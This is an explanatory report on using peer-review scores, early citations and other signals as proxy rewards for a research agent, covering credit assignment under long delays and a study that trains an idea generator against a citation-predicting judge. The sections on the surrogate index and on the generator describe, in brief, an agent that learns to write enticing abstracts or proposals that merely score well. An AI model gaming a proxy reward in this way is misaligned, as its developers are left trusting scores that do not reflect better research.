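The citations a paper gets in its first two years predict its later citations fairly well. Reviewers' scores predict them only weakly, and neither signal is a good way to identify the few papers that will matter most. A developer who cannot run the deciding experiment may still want to use one of these signals as a proxy reward. Nearly all the evidence for them uses later citations as the outcome, so it concerns recognition rather than truth or usefulness.

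### Two committees for the same papers

The programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. The reviewers did not know which papers were in the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that both committees reviewed.

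| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. That looks fairly low because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half. This was still better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have agreed on about a quarter of their acceptances. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other rejected about 82%, compared with 75% expected by chance.

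The experiment included so few acceptances that the true rate of agreement on them could be anywhere from about 38% to 64%. But NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, and according to *PaperScorer* (2026), the second committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and their personal opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on about 63% of acceptances. Adding reviewers would raise that figure, with diminishing returns. More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions, since two committees that judged papers only by the length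 of their reference lists would agree perfectly.

### Scores and citations seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the citations the papers had received by 2021. They used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, which is no evidence of a relationship. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. The correlation for these was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

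Part of the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 may come from how the papers were divided. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with later success. If their scores were identical, we couldn't use them to predict which papers would succeed, even if scores were an excellent predictor across all submissions.

Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula estimates its effect. Let r be the correlation among all submissions, and let u be the spread of scores in the selected group divided by their spread among all submissions. The correlation within the group is then

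*r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)*

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter, and r is 0.30. For accepted papers, u is about 0.49, which gives a correlation of 0.15. Rejected papers cover a wider range of scores, so u is about 0.73 and the correlation is 0.22. Reviewers who judged good and bad papers equally well would therefore still appear to be better at judging the bad ones.

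The figure for rejected papers matches the one Cortes and Lawrence found. Their figure for accepted papers is lower than 0.15, but only by about two standard errors. The conference also did not accept papers strictly by score, and the 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace may have differed from the rest. The data are therefore some evidence that reviewers had particular trouble telling good papers apart, but much weaker evidence than the original contrast implies. A later analysis fits the simpler explanation. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 between the scores and citation rates of 4,920 papers accepted at ICLR, another large machine learning conference.

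Combining accepted and rejected papers restores the full range of scores, but acceptance can itself raise a paper's citations by bringing it an audience. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found a correlation between scores and citations of 0.46 across all submissions to ICLR 2020, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. By the formula above, range restriction alone would have left a correlation of about 0.35 among the rejected papers. Exposure from acceptance probably explains some of the remaining difference. A reward based on acceptance would therefore partly measure publicity from the conference.

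A developer choosing among an agent's more promising proposals faces the same restriction as someone choosing among accepted papers. Even if scores correlate at 0.30 with later impact across all proposals, they will help much less in choosing between the good ones.

Reviewers predicted citations slightly better when asked directly about impact. The 2014 review form asked them to answer yes or no to whether the paper might have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and attract more citations. If so, rewarding an agent based on reviewers' confidence would teach it to write clearly, which is useful but has little to do with choosing ideas.

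### Authors' rankings and research that changes direction

Authors may know things about their papers that reviewers miss. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them, and 1,342 did so. Ranking prevents authors from calling all their papers excellent. Over 16 months, the accepted papers that authors had ranked highest received 27.4 citations on average, compared with 13.8 for those ranked lowest. Dividing the same authors' accepted papers by final review score instead gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6, a gap that could be due to chance.

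Twenty-two papers received more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, 14 had the highest review score among an author's submissions, and seven were rejected by the conference. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, had a lower score than its authors' other submissions. Authors' rankings identified slightly more of the highly cited papers than review scores did, but authors may have promoted the papers they liked best. The citation window was also far too short to identify papers that became influential slowly.

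In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) searched 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 for papers that changed the direction of later work. The main measure compares a paper's position in the citation network as seen from earlier work with its position as seen from later work. This measure had almost no correlation with review scores (at most 0.005 in absolute value). The data include rejected papers, so range restriction cannot explain this result.

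However, the measure is questionable. It placed Score-Based SDE, a prize-winning paper on diffusion models, at the 26th percentile, apparently because later work stayed close to what the paper had built on. It also counts only citations between ICLR papers, and recent submissions have had little time to influence later work. Huang's result is therefore better evidence that review scores fail to detect changes in research direction than that they fail to detect importance.

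### Venues, early citations and readers

Reviewers also influence where a paper appears, so the venue is another possible signal. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, compared venue with early citations for 3,710 papers on language processing published in 2016. A paper's citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.81 with its citations in 2020 and 0.64 with those in 2023. No venue had a correlation above 0.14 with citations in any year from 2016 to 2019.

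This comparison is somewhat unfair to venues. It tested each venue separately, so papers in every other good venue were grouped with workshop papers. Church and colleagues also compared groups of papers, using about a million biomedical publications from 2016. Papers with at least 20 citations in the year after publication averaged 56 citations in their fourth year. Papers in *Science*, which had the highest average of the 50 venues examined, averaged 30. Early citations therefore seem to be the better signal, although they arrive at least a year after the decision to publish.

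The length of that wait matters a great deal. Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2018), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, cite J. Wang's 2013 analysis of papers from 1980, in which the correlation between early citations and citation totals after 31 years rose from 0.27 in the first year to 0.76 by the third. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, studied 293,538 publications with Italian authors and found that the correlation with impact after 11 years rose from 0.39 in the year of publication to 0.72 two years later. Both long-term totals include the early citations, which raises the correlations somewhat. The yearly counts used by Church and colleagues avoid this.

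Readership provides an earlier signal than citations because people can save a paper before they write anything that cites it. Abramo and colleagues counted how many users of Mendeley, a program for organising references, had saved each paper. They added this count and other details, such as the journal's standing and the number of authors, to a statistical model. In the year of publication, these additions raised the share of variation explained from 67% to 76%. Two years later, they raised it only from 89% to 90%, because early citations already contained most of the same information.

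There is less evidence on whether social media attention predicts citations. Abramo and colleagues mention a 2011 finding by Gunther Eysenbach that papers with many tweets in their first few days tended to receive more citations later. They add that some fields and types of paper hardly appear on such platforms. Social media attention is also easy to manufacture. Stegehuis and colleagues left the length of a paper and its reference list out of their model because researchers could inflate them to get a more favourable prediction. They also left out authors' past success because using it would favour those who had already succeeded.

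The wording of later papers is harder to manipulate. In *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022) estimated how far each language-processing paper had spread new meanings of words, such as the technical sense of "attention". They compared papers from 2012 that covered similar topics and had the same number of early citations. Those in the top tenth for this kind of influence later received 14.5% more citations than those in the bottom half. The measure therefore adds some predictive information to early citation counts, but it takes two years to collect.

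### A model of how citations accumulate

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to explain why citation histories are so predictable. Their model has three parts. Papers with many citations attract more, every paper's novelty fades, and papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how strongly the research community responds to them. Together these give the total number of citations after time t:

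*total = 30 × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)*

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fitness λ determines how many citations the paper will eventually receive, μ determines how soon they come, and σ determines how widely they are spread over time. The number 30 is the typical length of a reference list. As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches 30 × (exp(λ) − 1), regardless of μ and σ.

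Suppose two papers both have λ = 2 and σ = 1, so each will end up with about 192 citations. With t in years, μ is ln 3 for the first and ln 12 for the second. After five years the first has about 90 citations and the second has 14. Anyone who compared the counts would greatly underrate the second paper. Fitting the model to the shape of each curve could correct this, but 14 citations provide very little information about a curve's shape.

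Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within the range it had predicted. A forecast with that success rate could still be wrong about every one of the most important 1% of papers.

"Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact" (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) shows that early and long-term citations are correlated for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down for those with the most long-term citations. Early counts therefore understate some of the most influential work. Wang, Song and Barabási also acknowledge that their model cannot handle delayed impact, such as the surge of citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks four decades after its publication.

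### When one idea in a hundred matters

Even an accurate signal will mostly flag unimportant ideas if important ones are rare. Suppose that 1% of ideas are important, and that a signal flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 ideas, it would flag 80 important ones and 990 unimportant ones, so about 7.5% of the flagged ideas would be important.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
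| Important | 80 | 20 |
| Unimportant | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged ideas, or about 7.5%, are important. The signal is still useful, because a flagged idea is more than seven times as likely to be important as one picked at random. But if the developer rewards every flagged idea, more than nine in ten rewards will go to unimportant ideas. For half of the flagged ideas to be important, the signal could flag only about 0.8% of the unimportant ones, instead of 10%.

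The same problem appears in Su and colleagues' study, in which authors ranked their own papers. Only 4.2% of the top-ranked papers received more than 100 citations, although this was about three times the share among the lowest-ranked papers.

A second signal would help if its mistakes were independent of the first signal's. If it were equally accurate and the developer rewarded only ideas that both signals flagged, 64 important ideas and 99 unimportant ones would remain, so 39% would be important. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because a fashionable topic can impress reviewers, attract readers and bring early citations.

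Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a signal. The signal in the table classifies 89.9% of ideas correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time and find no important ideas. A high correlation can also mislead, since it may mostly reflect how well the signal separates ordinary papers from slightly better ones.

The 80% success rate could also hide a consistent failure to identify ideas that succeed late. Suppose that 85 of the 100 important ideas succeed quickly and 15 succeed late. A signal that identifies 79 of the quick ones and one of the late ones still has an 80% success rate, but it misses 14 of the 15 late ones.

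Papers with no early citations very rarely succeed later. Church and colleagues found that of the 265,090 biomedical papers from 2016 with no citations in the following year, at least 47 received 47 or more citations in their fourth year, or about one in 5,600. Rewarding every uncited paper to include these few would be pointless.

Testing whether any signal can do this also requires a great many papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ICLR papers, but only 13 papers in its sample had high impact, and it describes the resulting counts as very noisy. If a method found ten of those 13, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%. If only two of the 13 had succeeded late, we would learn almost nothing about how well the method finds late successes.

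## What do long delays and noisy outcomes do to a learning agent?

Late outcomes are hard to learn from even after they arrive. This matters if early signals miss most late successes and a developer decides to wait and train the agent on the real outcomes instead. The usual formula for adding up rewards gives less weight to later ones, and important successes are so rare that it takes thousands of finished projects to tell good judgement from luck. Researchers have developed ways of learning from delayed rewards, but mostly for games and other tasks that an agent can repeat many times.

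### Discounting late rewards

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to increase its discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less. With one step a year, the definition that Pignatelli and colleagues give becomes

*return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …*

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward after one year, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 *Nature* paper. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after 16 years adds only 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, to the return. The agent would rather have an idea worth 0.21 next year.

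A discount makes sense if late benefits are worth less, perhaps because a better method may have replaced the idea by then. A developer who doesn't believe this can set γ to 1, and the agent will value early and late rewards equally. However, it will still have to wait for the late rewards, which will be just as noisy.

Noise grows with time because unrelated events accumulate. Suppose a good idea adds 1 to a laboratory's results, and each year other events add or subtract a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of these random amounts has a standard deviation of 1 after one year and 4 after sixteen. To estimate the idea's contribution with a standard error of 0.5, the developer needs 4 finished projects if the outcome is known after one year, but 64 if it takes sixteen.

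### Windows that close too early

Most developers wouldn't wait 16 years, so they would probably count citations over a shorter window. For example, idea A might get 50 citations a year for three years and then none, while idea B gets 2 a year for eight years and then 200 a year.

| Citation window | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 150 | 6 |
| 5 years | 150 | 10 |
| 8 years | 150 | 16 |
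| 10 years | 150 | 416 |
| 20 years | 150 | 2,416 |

B catches up with A at about 8.7 years, when 16 + 200 × (t − 8) = 150. If the window is any shorter, the agent gets more reward for A.

In this example, a short window distorts the comparison more than a discount does. With γ at 0.9 and citations counted at the end of each year, the discounted 20-year totals are about 122 for A and 566 for B. The discount lowers B's total, but B still ranks well ahead of A. A five-year window reverses the order because it leaves out all later citations.

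### Telling skill from luck

Now suppose that 1% of the ideas chosen by an old agent eventually succeed, compared with 2% of those chosen by a new one. The new agent is twice as good, but the developer has to work this out from the results. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula for the number of finished projects from each agent is

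*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)²*

This comes to about 2,300 projects for each agent, or 4,600 in all. With only 100 each, the worse agent would have more successes about 18% of the time, and the two would tie about 21% of the time.

A laboratory that finished 50 projects a year would need 92 years to complete 4,600. A company could start them all at once and wait only for the slowest, but it would have to pay for all of them. Training doesn't require a significance test before each update, since noise can average out over many small updates, but this still takes a lot of outcomes.

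Common outcomes are much easier to learn from than rare ones. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take only about 350 projects per agent. The developer therefore has a good reason to use an early result that many projects achieve, provided it is related to the rare success they care about.

### Sharing the credit for a joint success

The LSTM won handwriting contests only after other researchers added CTC, which let it learn from unaligned transcripts. In a simplified version of that history, each idea is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1. The developer could divide the credit between them in several ways.

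| Rule | Earlier idea | Later idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each idea alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All credit to the last step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if the idea is removed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Giving all the credit to the last step would teach an agent to finish other people's work and never start anything. The removal test gives credit to both ideas, but the total is twice the value they created together.

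The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average of what an idea contributes across every possible order of adding the ideas. Here, whichever of the two ideas is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1, so each idea averages one half.

This is fair in one sense, but it takes a lot of computation. The invented model of 2036 had 41 improvements. Each can be present or absent, which gives about 2.2 trillion combinations, and each combination would need its own training run. Sampling reduces the computation. For example, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the contributions of programs that work as a team by trying a sample of possible groups. But even a sample would require many training runs of a leading model.

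The result also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. If a third idea could have replaced the later one, the Shapley value gives two thirds of the credit to the earlier idea and one sixth to each of the other two. Anyone applying this to the history of machine learning would have to decide what people could have used instead of CTC, and nobody knows the full list.

### Temporal-difference learning

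The simplest way to learn from a late reward is to wait for the end of each attempt and average the totals, which researchers call the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning tries to avoid the wait by estimating a value, the expected return, for every state along the way. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current state towards

*reward + γ × estimate for the next state*

Suppose a research project goes from an idea to a small test, then to a large test, and finally to wide use, where it earns a reward of 1. The agent's estimates of each stage's value start at 0, the discount factor γ is 1, and each update completely replaces the old estimate. After one successful project, the estimate for the large test rises to 1. The estimate for the small test rises to 1 after the second success, and the estimate for the idea does so after the third. Real values would be lower because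 some projects fail. Once the estimates are good, the agent learns something useful as soon as a project reaches a promising stage.

Replaying the record of one finished project can also move the reward back through the stages, but it adds no new information about how often such projects succeed. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

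The method also depends on being able to tell promising states from unpromising ones. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) built a small task in which the first decision settles the outcome, but every state before the last looks the same whichever decision the agent made. Even without discounting, an agent that relied on the values of those intermediate states could not learn well. An agent that used complete returns could learn, but did worse as the intermediate rewards became noisier. The memory method proposed in 2026 is in a similar position, because nothing in its record distinguishes it from a useless idea until 2031.

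Some versions of temporal-difference learning give more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that time is only a rough guide to relevance, and in their task the most distant decision mattered most. In 2036, the same rule would give the most credit to whoever made the last improvement.

### Reward redistribution

RUDDER moves the reward from the end of an episode to the steps that made it likely. It trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every step, then rewards each step by the change in that prediction. It adds any remaining prediction error to the reward at the last step, so the total reward and the best policy stay the same.

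Suppose the predicted return for a research project is 0.05 when the agent proposes the idea, 0.05 after publication, 0.60 after a successful large test, and 1 once everyone uses the method. Each step is credited with the change in the prediction, so the steps receive 0.05, 0, 0.55 and 0.40. The proposal receives very little because the predictor could not identify it as good. If the predictor had been trained on many similar projects that succeeded, it might have predicted 0.70 at the start, and the proposal would have received most of the credit. Reward redistribution can therefore credit a good decision early only after the predictor has been trained on enough similar finished projects.

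Later events can also hide the contribution of earlier ones. A predictor given the contest results of 2012 can forecast the success of deep networks without using anything from 1986. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and counter it by giving the predictor mainly the changes between consecutive steps.

RUDDER was tested on 52 Atari games against the same learning method without reward redistribution, with each agent training on 200 million frames of a game. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had higher scores at the end of training in 29. Its overall advantage was modest, but the improvement was considerable in four games chosen for their delayed rewards. RUDDER has trouble with very long sequences, and it sometimes rewards steps that had nothing to do with the result.

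### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how much more likely a particular choice becomes once we know what happened. Let π be the probability that the agent makes the choice, and h the probability that it made the choice given the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

*h / π = probability of the outcome after that choice / overall probability of the outcome*

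For instance, an agent might choose theoretical ideas 10% of the time, while 30% of its successful projects began with one. The ratio of 3 means that success is three times as likely after a theoretical idea as it is on average. If the ratio is 1, the choice made no difference, and the method ignores that reward when it evaluates the choice, which removes much of the irrelevant noise. One finished project can also update the estimates for options the agent did not choose, which helps when the agent rarely tries a good option.

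In the task where the first decision determined the outcome, the version that worked backward from the final state handled noise best. Another version, which worked backward from the total reward, did about as well as an ordinary method because it first had to learn how the noise behaved.

The weak point is h, which has to be estimated from data. If 1% of 2,300 projects succeed, and seven of those 23 successes began with a theoretical idea, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and the ratio from 1.5 to 5. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *GraphHCA* (2026) still describes estimating them as the method's practical difficulty.

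### What research history lacks

Researchers can get comparable episodes from a language-model agent by giving it the same task many times. A popular method, described in *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), samples several attempts and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every step in an attempt gets the same score, so the method cannot identify the step that mattered. *Self-Credit* (2026) makes the scores more specific by having the model identify its critical turns, then comparing those turns across successful and failed attempts at the same task. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER to the written reasoning of language models.

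An Atari game restarts from nearly the same screen every time, but a research field hardly ever returns to an earlier state. Werbos's committee did not give him computer time in 1974, and we cannot rerun that year to see what would have happened if it had. We can treat different ideas as repeated attempts, but backpropagation and attention differed in their fields, their hardware and the existing related work.

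A language model might fill the gap with its general knowledge. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates h by showing the model the outcome and measuring the probability it then assigns to each action. This is reasonable for tasks such as web navigation, but for the history of machine learning, the model would probably repeat accounts from its training data, including those that leave out Linnainmaa.

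The 2026 survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in training language models by reinforcement learning, and argues that the problem grows with task complexity. It covers tasks that end and can be restarted, so assigning credit over a decade of research is even harder.

### The surrogate index

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate job training or schooling, and they have a method that does not require repeating the whole process. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. They use data from an experiment too recent for the late outcome to be known, along with a second dataset of older cases that includes both the early measures and the late outcome. The second dataset need not record who received the treatment.

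A developer could randomly assign 1,000 projects to an old or a new agent, then record how many groups repeat each result and how many citations it receives within a year. The long-term outcome might be the number of leading models that use the idea ten years later. Suppose that among older projects, each early repetition is associated with 0.3 more models, and every ten early citations with 0.05 more. If the new agent raises repetitions by 0.4 and citations by 6 per project, its estimated long-term effect is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15 more models per project.

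This works only if the early measures capture the action's whole effect on the outcome. Once we know a project's early measures and starting characteristics, knowing which agent chose it must not help us predict its outcome. An idea that shows its value only at large scale breaks this condition, because the first-year measures miss its main effect. The same early results must also predict the same late outcome in the older cases as in the new ones. The growth of machine learning alone can break this second condition, since ten citations mean less in a larger field.

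Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so clicks would overstate its value. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error. Similarly, a research agent that had learned to write enticing abstracts would get more citations without doing better research. Counting repetitions of its work as well would reduce the exaggeration.

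Hidden causes are another source of error. Well-funded groups may get more early citations and more later success, even if the citations don't cause the success. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding can make the estimates too high, and that a change can even improve the early measures while making the late outcome worse.

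The main test by Athey and colleagues used a Californian job training programme with nine years of results. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the relationship between early and late outcomes from three others. Using only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, their estimate came close to the true long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than with the nine-year data. The error is smaller because the prediction leaves out later variation unrelated to the training.

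This is a good result for one programme, but Athey and colleagues could check it only because they had the nine-year outcomes. They prove that, without such data, the central assumptions have no testable consequences. They therefore suggest building a library of early measures that have matched late outcomes in several studies, but nobody has such a library for research ideas.

### Experience from online platforms

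Companies that run websites have far more data than anyone who studies research ideas. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 mostly short experiments a year. The experts agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

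The exceptions are more worrying for research. Facebook once relaxed its rules against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Such reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content, and a reward for research ideas is also meant to measure quality. Two months is also very short compared with the delays in the history of machine learning.

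An early measure can work better as a predictor of a long-term outcome than as a substitute for it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business that chose which customers to target by predicting their revenue over 18 months. Choosing them by their revenue in the first one to six months was not detectably better than what the business had already been doing, although the same early data helped predict the 18-month total.

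Sigerson and colleagues also report that an index learned from one kind of experiment may mislead in another, and that old indices go out of date. One participant described how a team that knows activity after 7 days is linked to activity after 60 days could exploit the link by sending users a notification every seven days. This would raise 7-day activity without necessarily changing 60-day activity. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, yet many organisations have run too few of them to learn an index that way.

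### The field changes during the wait

Even a perfectly measured outcome may arrive too late to be useful. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and gets the reward after a fixed delay. If the best option stays the same for only about as long as the delay, the learner cannot learn which option is currently best, because every reward is out of date when it arrives.

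The LSTM comes close to this, because it spent less time as the leading network for sequences than it took to start winning contests. An agent rewarded in 2016 for proposing the LSTM in 1997 would have learned to favour recurrent networks just before they lost their lead. It might have learned something more general, such as the value of a path that keeps error signals from fading, but it could not tell from a single number which lesson to draw.

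Vernade and colleagues found a way to reduce the harm from delays when the learner gets an early signal whose relation to the final outcome stays the same. Their example is an online bookshop. The popularity of books changes quickly, but they assume that the chance of someone reading a book they have downloaded doesn't change over time. The learner can then use recent data to estimate which books people download, and all its past data to estimate how often they read them. As a result, the delay no longer causes new losses every time popularity changes.

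Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much such signals can reduce regret, the learner's total loss compared with always choosing the best option. If the link between signal and outcome can change arbitrarily, early signals do not slow the growth of regret. If the link is random but fixed, they help as long as there are fewer kinds of signal than steps in the delay. With ten options, five kinds of signal and a delay of 1,000 steps, regret grows about eight times more slowly, ignoring logarithmic terms.

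For research, the fixed link might be between several groups repeating a result and its later use. That seems more stable than the link between citations and later use, but this is a guess, and the link would fail whenever new hardware changed which results matter.

### New outcomes and old ones

A developer who trains an agent on new proposals has to wait for every outcome. Some developers train on published papers and their citations instead, because the delays in old records have already passed.

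Old records still have the problems of luck and shared credit, and they contain less information than their size suggests. For example, many ideas about deep networks succeeded together when GPUs became widely available. If the outcomes in each group of 50 related papers have a correlation of 0.2, then 2,300 papers give the developer about as much information as 213 independent ones. The records also cover only ideas that people tried and published, so they contain no outcome for an agent's proposal that nobody has attempted.

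The citation window also limits how recent the lessons can be. In October 2026, a ten-year window leaves only papers published by October 2016, before the Transformer. A five-year window extends the data to 2021, but it would rank idea A above idea B. With any window, the developer would have to track some of the agent's own proposals for years to learn whether lessons from old papers still apply to new ones.

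## What happens when research agents are trained to predict citations?

Tong and colleagues trained language models on citation records, which made them better at predicting which of two papers researchers have cited more. They then used one such model's scores to train another model to propose ideas that score highly. But nobody has carried out the proposed ideas, and the newest papers in the tests had less than two years to gather citations. Using old records saves a developer from waiting for outcomes, but a paper that was rarely cited for its first ten years is still treated as a bad example if the developer counts only the citations from those years.

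### A judge that picks the more-cited paper

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million arXiv papers from 2024 or earlier. They paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date, so that neither had an advantage from its field or age. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. They would exclude papers with 100 and 75 citations, for example, because the gap is only 25% of the larger count. This produced 720,341 pairs, of which 83% came from physics and about 10% from computer science.

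The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper will have more citations. During training it answers each question eight times. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. All the feedback comes from citation counts, so no expert has to rate anything.

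The test pairs are easier than many of the training pairs, because the main test requires the citation counts in each pair to differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the larger count. But the scoring is strict. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These results are for the larger of the two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters.

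| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training helped the judge, but did not put it far ahead of leading models. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, and it beat the judge 87.5% to 83.5% on the computer science pairs.

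The result for 2025 is good evidence that the judge can predict early citations. The citations were counted on 22 July 2026, when the papers were about seven to 19 months old. In computer science and physics, the two papers in each pair also had to differ by at least 32 citations. The test therefore measures how well the judge identifies papers that became popular almost immediately.

The 88.5% on review scores comes from unusually clear cases. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers were less confident or disagreed more, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average score. The median gap between the paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can distinguish excellent submissions from terrible ones may still be poor at choosing among good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found that, among good submissions, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with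 later citations.

Training also improved the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 points in two further tests, one comparing papers linked to the same computer science professor and the other comparing papers on similar topics. These results make it less likely that the judge merely recognises well-known researchers or fashionable topics.

### From judging papers to proposing ideas

The second model, the generator, reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and writes eight versions of a title and abstract for a follow-up. The judge compares all 28 pairs of versions. Each version's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so winning five gives a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The judge doesn't have to score ideas on an absolute scale, but this also means that the best of eight useless ideas can receive the full reward of 1.

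A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy on the main test, trained the generator. After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of the model it started from in 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and in 83.0% of comparisons that used starting papers from later in 2025.

Three other language models decided these wins by majority vote. They received the same instruction as the judge in the generator's training, which was to say which of two papers had more citations. Their majority vote was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, which Tong and colleagues offer as evidence that it is a reasonable measure. Unlike those papers, the generator's ideas have no citations to check the vote against, so the 81.5% shows that the generator learned to write proposals that language models expect to do well. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any of the ideas by experiment.

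A control experiment suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on citation data. When the 4-billion-parameter model acted as judge without citation training, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons with the starting model, and 70.5% on the later papers. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 points in one test and 12.5 in the other. The rest of the improvement came from rewarding whatever an ordinary language model already predicted researchers would cite.

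The generator's starting papers were all highly cited papers from 2025, so every idea follows up on work that had already attracted attention. The generator is therefore not trained to find a neglected paper worth building on, such as Linnainmaa's thesis.

### Comparing ideas for the same goal

Kale and colleagues criticise the use of loosely matched pairs because, when two papers pursue different goals, a judge can succeed by noticing which topic is popular or how impressively an abstract describes its results. Their system scores an idea together with the goal it is meant to achieve. A language model extracts both from a computer science paper, leaving out the experimental results.

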